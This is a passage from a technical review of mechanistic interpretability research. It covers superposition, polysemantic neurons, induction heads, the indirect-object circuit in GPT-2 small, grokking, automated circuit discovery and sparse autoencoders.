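Five directions in two dimensions overlap a good deal, but a layer with thousands of neurons can fit many more directions with little overlap. It has room for only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has neurons, while the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

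This is because Wᵢ·Wⱼ adds up one small product per dimension, some positive and some negative, and these mostly cancel. For two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the result is typically around 1/√m. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, so the two directions are usually within a degree of a right angle, and one active feature hardly disturbs another. But if 100 other features are active, their random contributions typically add up to √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, and with 2,500 they reach 0.5, so the features still have to be sparse.

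This also limits how many features a layer can hold in practice. If each feature is active a fixed share of the time, adding features increases the number active at once. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering mostly-zero lists from fewer measurements than entries, imply that the number of dimensions m must be at least proportional to n × p × log(1/p), where n is the number of features and p is the share of the time each is active. For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Rarer features raise this limit, by nearly sevenfold if p falls from 1% to 0.1%.

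A layer may store features that the next layer cannot use. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that recovering every combination of k active features with a single linear map requires a width nearly proportional to k². Slower methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network's next layer applies only one linear map and a simple cut-off, so it is more limited than storage capacity alone might suggest.

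### From overlapping directions to polysemantic neurons

Like the residual stream, the short list h has no natural units. To study neurons, the researchers applied a ReLU to h as well, which makes each entry a natural unit. They trained this version with ten features and five neurons. When the features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature and the network ignored the other five features. When they were active only 5% to 8% of the time, the network stored eight features and every neuron was polysemantic.

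Another version had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. At intermediate sparsity it contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and those for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of their strongest activations would come from the main feature, and the mixture would show up only in the weaker ones. A researcher who looked only at the top examples would call such a neuron monosemantic.

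### What carries over to real networks

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt that superposition occurs in these small networks. Redwood also found that the boundaries between phases looked quite different with other activation functions, which neurons apply to their summed inputs.

The toy model also fits some observations of real networks. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as expected if later layers represent rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. That layer may have to distinguish many rare uses of a single token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

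But the experiment built in several of the conditions needed for superposition. The researchers chose the features, made them sparse, used more of them than the network had dimensions, and rewarded the network for reproducing them all. Nobody knows what the features of a real network are, how rare they are or how much each one matters. The researchers used "feature" to mean a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit this definition is slightly circular, and nobody can check whether a property meets it by looking at the smaller network alone. They listed finding a statistical test for superposition as an open problem.

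The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition under plausible conditions, but not that those conditions hold in language models or that superposition causes most of the polysemantic neurons found there.

### Other routes to the same symptom

Neurons can be polysemantic even when the directions that represent features don't overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "cat" with weights of 0.7 and 0.7, and "car" with weights of 0.7 and −0.7. Both neurons change with both features, so each looks polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a rotation would give each feature its own axis. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, regardless of whether individual neurons look polysemantic. If a rotation were always enough to separate the features, researchers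 would need to find better axes but would not have to look for more features than neurons.

Polysemanticity may also arise by accident during training. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that a network can form polysemantic neurons even when it has plenty of neurons for all its features. The weights are random before training, so each feature matches one neuron slightly better than the rest. If training also penalizes spreading a feature over many neurons, the best-matching neuron tends to become the only one that represents the feature. Occasionally the same neuron is the best match for two features, and training strengthens both connections.

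With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting on the same neuron, so the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. In a simple model, about half of these pairs survive training, because two features can share a neuron harmlessly if they have opposite signs. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the same calculation gives roughly 64 polysemantic neurons. That is a substantial share but still a minority, so such accidents seem unlikely to be the main reason most neurons in a language model looked unreadable. The simple model also never has two features active at once. If features were sometimes active together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, which training could reduce by separating them.

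Some neurons may look polysemantic because of how researchers sort the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate such a neuron may all contain the same word. A neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks would seem to mix geography with finance, although it may just detect the word "bank".

These explanations can all be true of different neurons. If polysemantic neurons arise by accident, a better training procedure could remove them with little loss of performance, but if they result from superposition, removing them should make the network worse, because it relies on them to store extra features. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of this trade-off.

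### Trying to train the problem away

The *Softmax Linear Units* experiment, from June 2022, gives one such measurement. Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of language models with one meant to encourage a single neuron per feature. They called it SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with far larger shares for the larger numbers. Multiplying each number by its share leaves a strong activation in one neuron almost intact but shrinks a feature that is spread over several:

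SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

The neurons became easier to interpret, but the models typically performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. The team then restored the performance by adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU to rescale the layer's activations to a standard size. In blinded tests, a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

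LayerNorm may have restored the performance by undoing part of the change. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks it, and LayerNorm can then scale it back up for the next layer to use. The researchers examined the activations before LayerNorm, where such features are faint. They found theoretical and experimental signs that SoLU had made some features clearer and others even harder to find.

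The researchers took the result as moderate evidence for superposition. Superposition would explain why performance fell without LayerNorm, but almost any severe restriction on a layer's activations might lower performance somewhat. The signs of hidden features are more specific evidence, since they suggest that the network kept storing features across several neurons when it could.

*Toy Models of Superposition* discusses other ways to build networks without superposition. Penalizing the total activation of the hidden layer removes superposition from the toy models but raises their loss. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of their neurons on each token, might be able to use more neurons for the same amount of computation and so need less superposition. Nobody knew whether either approach could produce a competitive language model with readable neurons.

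The alternative was to leave the network unchanged and look for the overlapping directions after training, which researchers later did with sparse autoencoders. In 2022 this looked like a major engineering problem, because researchers might have to look for a thousand or more times as many directions as there were neurons, and they had no easy way to tell the right number.

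## Tracing circuits in language models by hand, 2021 to 2023

Researchers still could not interpret most MLP neurons, but they made progress on attention layers, the transformer's other type of layer. Between 2021 and 2023 they traced several circuits made up mainly of attention heads, first in toy models and then in working language models.

### Why attention heads were easier than neurons

A transformer has far fewer attention heads than neurons. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 36,864 neurons but only 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers), few enough for one person to look at them all.

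Heads are also mathematically simpler. Elhage and colleagues write a head's output for token i as

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. The table of weights W_V reads information from token j's stream, and W_O writes it into token i's. Nothing but multiplication happens between reading and writing, so researchers can multiply the two tables into one. The shares of attention come from

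A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

W_Q turns the current token's stream into a "query", and W_K turns each available token's stream into a "key". A token gets more attention the better its key matches the query.

In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, researchers can multiply the weight matrices together, from input tokens to predictions, to get two large tables for each attention head. One gives the strength of attention between every pair of tokens, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues read individual rules from these tables, such as "if the current token is 'in' and 'keep' came earlier, make 'mind' more likely".

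The researchers could also find a model's mistakes by reading these tables. If the same head handles "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because its output depends only on the token it attends to, which is "keep" in every case. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared this kind of understanding to knowing how to query a large database, since they could understand any entry but couldn't keep all of them in mind.

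The multiplication can't continue through MLP layers, because each neuron applies a cut-off or similar function, so no single table describes the layer for every input. Researchers also have to know when each neuron is active, and superposition seemed to make this hard to describe. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many heads interact with these layers, so Elhage and colleagues expected to understand less than a third of the parameters without understanding MLP layers.

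### How an induction head completes a repeated sequence

In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that in their two-layer model, this mostly produced induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

Suppose a text contains A B … A, where A is "Durs" and B is "ley", and the model has to predict what follows the second "Durs". The circuit works in four steps:

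1. At B, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a record of it to B's stream. That stream now represents both "this token is B" and "the previous token was A".
2. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer computes a query that matches any token whose previous token was A.
3. B's key matches this query, so the induction head gives B most of its attention.
4. The induction head copies B into the stream at the second A, which raises B's score as the next token.

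A standard one-layer model cannot do this because its heads compute their keys before any token's stream contains information about the previous token. A two-layer model can apply the rule to any A and B. When Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which was nothing like its training text, the induction heads still attended to the right places. The multiplied-out weights also had the mathematical pattern expected of tables that match identical tokens and copy them.

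### From copying to learning from context

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, even though their weights do not change as they process it. Researchers call this in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it, including cases where the repetition is only approximate. They measured it as

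loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token,

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

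The timing alone does not show that one caused the other. The models might have learned to combine layers at that point, which would have made induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer what it needs to form an induction head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

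The strongest evidence came from removing the induction heads in small attention-only models, which have no MLP layers; nearly all in-context learning disappeared. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, and they had only 15 snapshots of those models from training. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" for large ones. In the large models, they identified induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, because tracing the weights through MLP layers was too complicated.

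Later work suggests that induction heads are important but that other mechanisms may also contribute. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of removing all induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that the training time needed for induction heads to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

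### Patching a sentence about Mary and John

Researchers first found induction heads in toy models. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the circuit behind an ordinary piece of grammar in GPT-2 small. Their example was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

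GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely.

To find the heads responsible, the team used a form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In its basic form, it works like this:

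1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with the saved one. Let the rest of the model recompute, and see how much the difference between "Mary" and "John" changes.

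If the difference drops sharply, the head was supplying information about which name to choose. The replacement still carries what the two sentences share, including that a name should come next, so patching is more selective than setting the head's output to zero.

Basic patching cannot show whether a head affects the prediction directly or through a later head. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes only what a head sends to a chosen destination. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output, then looked for heads that influenced the ones they had found.

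### The circuit in GPT-2 small

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table combines the three classes that detect the repeated name.

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before and record where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Move this information to the last token, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
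| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly copy "Mary" if the regular name movers stop working |

Each role has some evidence of its own. To check that the name movers copy names in general, the researchers calculated what these heads would write if they attended only to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first appearance, and that the position matters more. The induction heads help supply this position, a different job from the copying they do in toy models.

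When the team switched off all three name movers, they found to their surprise that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over. Redundancy complicates ablating heads just as it complicates ablating neurons. The researchers suspect that this redundancy came from dropout, a technique that randomly switched off parts of GPT-2 during training.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small for faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit could do the task without the model's other attention heads. The test replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference between the correct and incorrect names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative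 heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, even though those heads are known to affect the prediction, so a high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete.

Completeness is a harder test. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough to do the task, finding one of them gives perfect faithfulness but only half the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results:

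incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and K the set of heads removed. The two stayed close when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. When the researchers searched for the worst set, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. The circuit explains normal behavior well but fails to predict what the model does after some combinations of heads are removed.

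The explanation did predict a weakness. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the insertion. Inserting a sentence about John instead had no such effect. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

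Wang and colleagues did not explain the role of the MLP layers, which they left to later work. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task with all of them removed.

### A network that researchers explained completely

Neel Nanda and colleagues gave a much fuller account of a tiny network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the sum of 55 and 71 is 13 instead of 126.

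The network first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply, a pattern researchers call grokking. By then it had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a becomes the angle

θₐ = 2πka/113.

The network can then add two angles with standard identities such as

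cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

For k = 1, 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. Their sum is 401.4°, which is the same direction as 41.4°, the angle for 13, so adding the angles wraps the result around without a separate step.

To choose an answer c, the network scores each candidate by roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With only the frequency k = 1, 12 and 14 would each score 0.998, barely below the score of 1 for the correct answer, 13. The network adds the terms for several frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one frequency usually scores lower on others.

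The researchers tested this by removing frequencies from the network's computation. Keeping only the important ones showed how well the algorithm worked alone, and removing them showed how much the network still relied on memorization. Repeating these tests throughout training showed that the circuit formed gradually before accuracy on new examples jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls grokking the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated such measures.

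The modular addition task was unusually well suited to this analysis because it had only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and existing mathematics could describe the solution. Even so, the explanation does not cover every network that learns the task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers solve modular addition with one of two algorithms, which they named "Clock" and "Pizza".

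### The labor of finding a circuit

Researchers study language models one task at a time because the models perform far too many tasks for anyone to explain all their behavior by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a behavior, with example prompts and a way to measure it, then decide whether to study whole layers, heads or single neurons. They then run patching experiments to remove as many unnecessary connections as they can. They often repeat the process with different prompts or smaller components, and still have to work out what each remaining component does.

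Conmy and colleagues call this reliance on manual inspection "a major obstacle" to studying larger models and more behaviors. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues say how many hours it takes, but Wang's team of five studied one type of sentence in a small model and still omitted some checks "due to time constraints". In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name, so their explanation of the smaller model could not be applied unchanged.

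Finding which components matter for each behavior is a separate bottleneck from polysemantic neurons. Researchers would still have to do this work even if every component had a clear meaning.

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backward through the connections between components. For each connection, it substitutes the activation from a prompt that does not call for the behavior, and it deletes the connection permanently if

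D(new circuit) − D(old circuit) < τ.

D measures how far a circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023) tested ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits automatically, on circuits that people had already found. One of these, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a year later than 1517. For this circuit, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

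It was less reliable elsewhere. It tended to miss the negative name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit, because removing a head that lowers performance can look like an improvement. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Researchers studying an unknown circuit can't check the results against a known answer to learn which settings to trust.

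The published circuits are also imperfect standards for checking other results, since the people who traced them may have missed connections or included unnecessary ones. They are even less suitable for testing AI systems that may have been trained on descriptions of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary-and-John circuit, lists some of its heads and refers to published work on it, wrongly crediting that work to Anthropic.

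### The same methods in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried these methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" (2023) examines how Chinchilla gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter on multiple-choice questions. The smaller versions of the model could not have been used to study this. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the correct letter 26% of the time, about chance for four options, while the largest scored 68%.

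A transformer's final logits are a sum of contributions from its components, apart from a rescaling step, so the researchers could calculate every component's direct effect at once. The search found 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, that accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to the first question's letter.

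The "correct letter" heads were the most informative. They attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct answer and copy it into the prediction. Other heads supply them with information from the correct answer's text. The team could not satisfactorily explain some results, such as why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

Working out what the correct letter heads represent was harder. The researchers compressed the queries and keys of these heads to just three dimensions without hurting performance on questions labelled A to D. They guessed that these dimensions stood for "Nth item in a list", which should work for any labels, and tested the guess by changing the prompts:

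- Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introduction made little difference.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute.

The heads therefore seem to use both a general representation of list position and something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe what the heads do, but found that its neat variable names hid these exceptions. Someone relying on the program could wrongly predict how the model would handle unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

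One research team called manual circuit analysis "very labor intensive" and urged researchers to automate more of it. The team observed that researchers had become better at tracing where information flows than at understanding what that information is. Their study treated each of the 13 MLP layers as a single component and left the neurons inside for future work.

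## How sparse autoencoders replaced neurons with features, 2023 to 2024

By 2023 researchers could trace information between attention heads, but they had no good way to break an MLP layer into understandable parts. If superposition was the reason, the layer's features existed as overlapping directions, and researchers needed a way to find those directions in a trained model. The sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, became the popular method.

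### The algorithm

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations as a list of numbers, x, for each token. Nobody labels the text, and the language model's weights stay fixed. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained the following network on such lists.

An encoder turns x into a list f, with one number for each direction in the dictionary:

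f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c).

A decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

x̂ = W_d f + b.

W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of f is how much of that direction to add. For a layer with 512 neurons and a dictionary of 4,096 directions, x has 512 entries and f has 4,096.

Training adjusts both tables and both lists of constants to minimize

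loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, in which ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the entries of f (none of which can be negative) and λ is a number researchers choose. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than neurons could rebuild the same x in endless ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty favors the ways that use few directions in small amounts. Every direction must have length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty toward zero by scaling down f and lengthening the directions to match.

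A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a dictionary of directions, called SAE features, and a way to list the few that are active on any token. The features are unlabeled. To label one, someone reads the passages that activate it, much as they would read a neuron's dataset examples.

### A dictionary with three directions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The table shows two ways in which the decoder can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly:

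| Directions used | Sum | Penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) | 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 |

Mixtures of all three directions also reconstruct the activation exactly, with penalties between 2.0 and 2.8. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so the third direction alone gives the lowest loss because it has the lowest penalty. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), training can lower the loss by gradually turning one of the columns of W_d that way, which adds the direction to the dictionary.

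The arithmetic would be the same if (1, 0) and (0, 1) were two real features that usually occurred together in those proportions. The penalty would still be lower with one direction for the pair, so a sparse autoencoder can merge features that are separate in the model.

The encoder also has to find the sparser answer in a single step. If it only measured how well each direction matched the activation, it would get 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the decoder would add all three contributions to produce (2.4, 3.2), twice the original activation. The encoder can avoid this by using weights that differ from a feature's direction. With weights of (1, −0.75), the first feature gets 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0 for this activation but still gets 1 for the activation (1, 0). Bricken and colleagues found that trained encoders do something similar, tilting the weights of closely related features away from each other.

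The penalty has a side effect, which is that it makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 0.1, the loss in the example is lowest when the third feature has a value of 1.95 instead of 2, because the small error costs less than the penalty it saves. One variant of the method avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b) + c), loss = ‖x − x̂‖².

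With k = 1, the scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 become 0, 0 and 2.0, and the reconstruction is exact even with the simple encoder. Researchers can set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. In this simple form, though, every token has the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or a key word in a difficult argument.

### Why an old idea took until 2023 to catch on

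Neuroscientists had used the same principle for decades under the name "sparse coding". In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex represent images. Arora and colleagues later applied it to word vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a single word. Subramanian and colleagues did the same using a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Yun and colleagues learned a dictionary for the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer.

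The methods existed well before 2023, but researchers had less reason to use them to look for more directions than a layer has dimensions. According to Bricken and colleagues, Yun's dictionary had fewer directions than the residual stream had dimensions. Superposition implies that a layer contains more directions than dimensions. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to look for the extra directions and recommended dictionary learning, the general name for these methods, as one way to find them.

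At first Anthropic's team also tried training models without superposition, which they expected to perform worse but be much easier to study. They gave up on this approach after they trained models in which typically only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, to explain why training can favor polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. The input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and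 the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. This suggests that forcing a language model's neurons to be sparse won't make them readable, although the argument depends on the loss that language models use. Sparse autoencoders minimize squared error instead, which doesn't favor this kind of mixing in the same way.

The team also found that standard dictionary-learning algorithms overfitted, and worried that they might be too powerful, because a slow search could recover information from the activations that the model's own next layer could never use. A sparse autoencoder is about as limited as an MLP layer, so whatever it finds should be more accessible to the model. It is also fast enough to train on billions of activations.

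Lee Sharkey and colleagues were the first to focus on sparse autoencoders for this purpose, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. In an interim report, Sharkey's group used one to find a large set of directions in a one-layer transformer. Researchers then needed a way to judge thousands of directions without reading examples of each. This became practical in 2023, when OpenAI published a method that uses language models to write descriptions and score them.

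### First results in small language models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) were one of the groups that followed up Sharkey's report. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they studied two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, mainly at the residual stream. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. They used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder.

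The researchers compared directions by having GPT-4 describe what activates each one and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict its activations on other text. Each direction's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored well above single entries of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis or independent component analysis. These last two are standard statistical methods that can't find more directions than there are dimensions.

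The advantage was largest in the early layers of the smaller model. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer SAE features were barely better than the alternatives. Scores also varied widely between features. The first five listed in one early-layer dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Dictionaries with fewer directions than dimensions scored about as high as larger ones, so readable features are not in themselves evidence of superposition. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately.

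Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model does. They took sentences like the one about Mary and John, changed one of the names, and copied features one by one from the model's run on the changed sentence into its run on the original. They needed fewer and smaller edits to reproduce the new prediction than with principal components. In another test, ablating a feature for certain apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s", which often comes next in words such as "let's".

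The dictionaries still missed a lot. When the researchers replaced the activations of one layer in the smaller model with their reconstruction, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by more than a third. Although the residual stream was useful to study, the researchers had only mixed success with MLP layers, where earlier work had stalled. In an MLP dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active often enough to label, which left fewer usable features than neurons.

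### Taking apart an MLP layer

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They recorded activations from 40 million passages and trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion of those activations. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, or up to 256 per neuron. To reduce the number of features that never activated, they periodically reset these "dead" features to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

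Their most detailed study used a dictionary of 4,096 features, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share is 98% at high activations and 25% at the lowest. The researchers also searched for Arabic in the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and found only one passage, for one neuron. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Anyone who examined only the neurons would have missed that the model represents Arabic separately.

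The researchers then compared typical features with typical neurons. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated examples without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The examples covered the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only the examples that activate them most. He scored each slice of the range out of 14, based on how confident he was in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the activating text and the effect on the model's predictions.

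The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not guess what it represented. The median score for the features' slices was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is very large, but the scores come from one rater, who was an author, and cover only 162 features and neurons. The team had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they were dead or almost never active. Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. In 74% of cases, a language model given a description of a feature could tell which tokens the feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

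A sparse autoencoder could also find patterns in the text that the model itself doesn't use. Two further experiments make this unlikely as a general explanation:

- The team shuffled the transformer's weights at random and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others.
- They trained a second transformer from a different random start. The typical feature had a counterpart in the second model with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. For the Arabic feature the correlation was 0.91.

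Neel Nanda independently replicated the core results on another one-layer model. He found that 92% of the features were spread over more than ten neurons, and only 4% were well explained by a single neuron. But more than half of the features he found were hardly ever active and had nearly identical encoder weights, and he could not interpret the direction they shared.

To measure how much of the layer the features captured, the Anthropic team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This hurt the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the activations altogether, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. These percentages include the contribution of features that nobody can interpret.

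Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. The dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The researchers thought the penalty might be partly responsible, because one feature for "the" in physics incurs a smaller penalty than a feature for "the" plus another for physics. But they suspected that the model treats some of these combinations separately, since that would let it predict the next word more precisely.

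### Why this changed the pace

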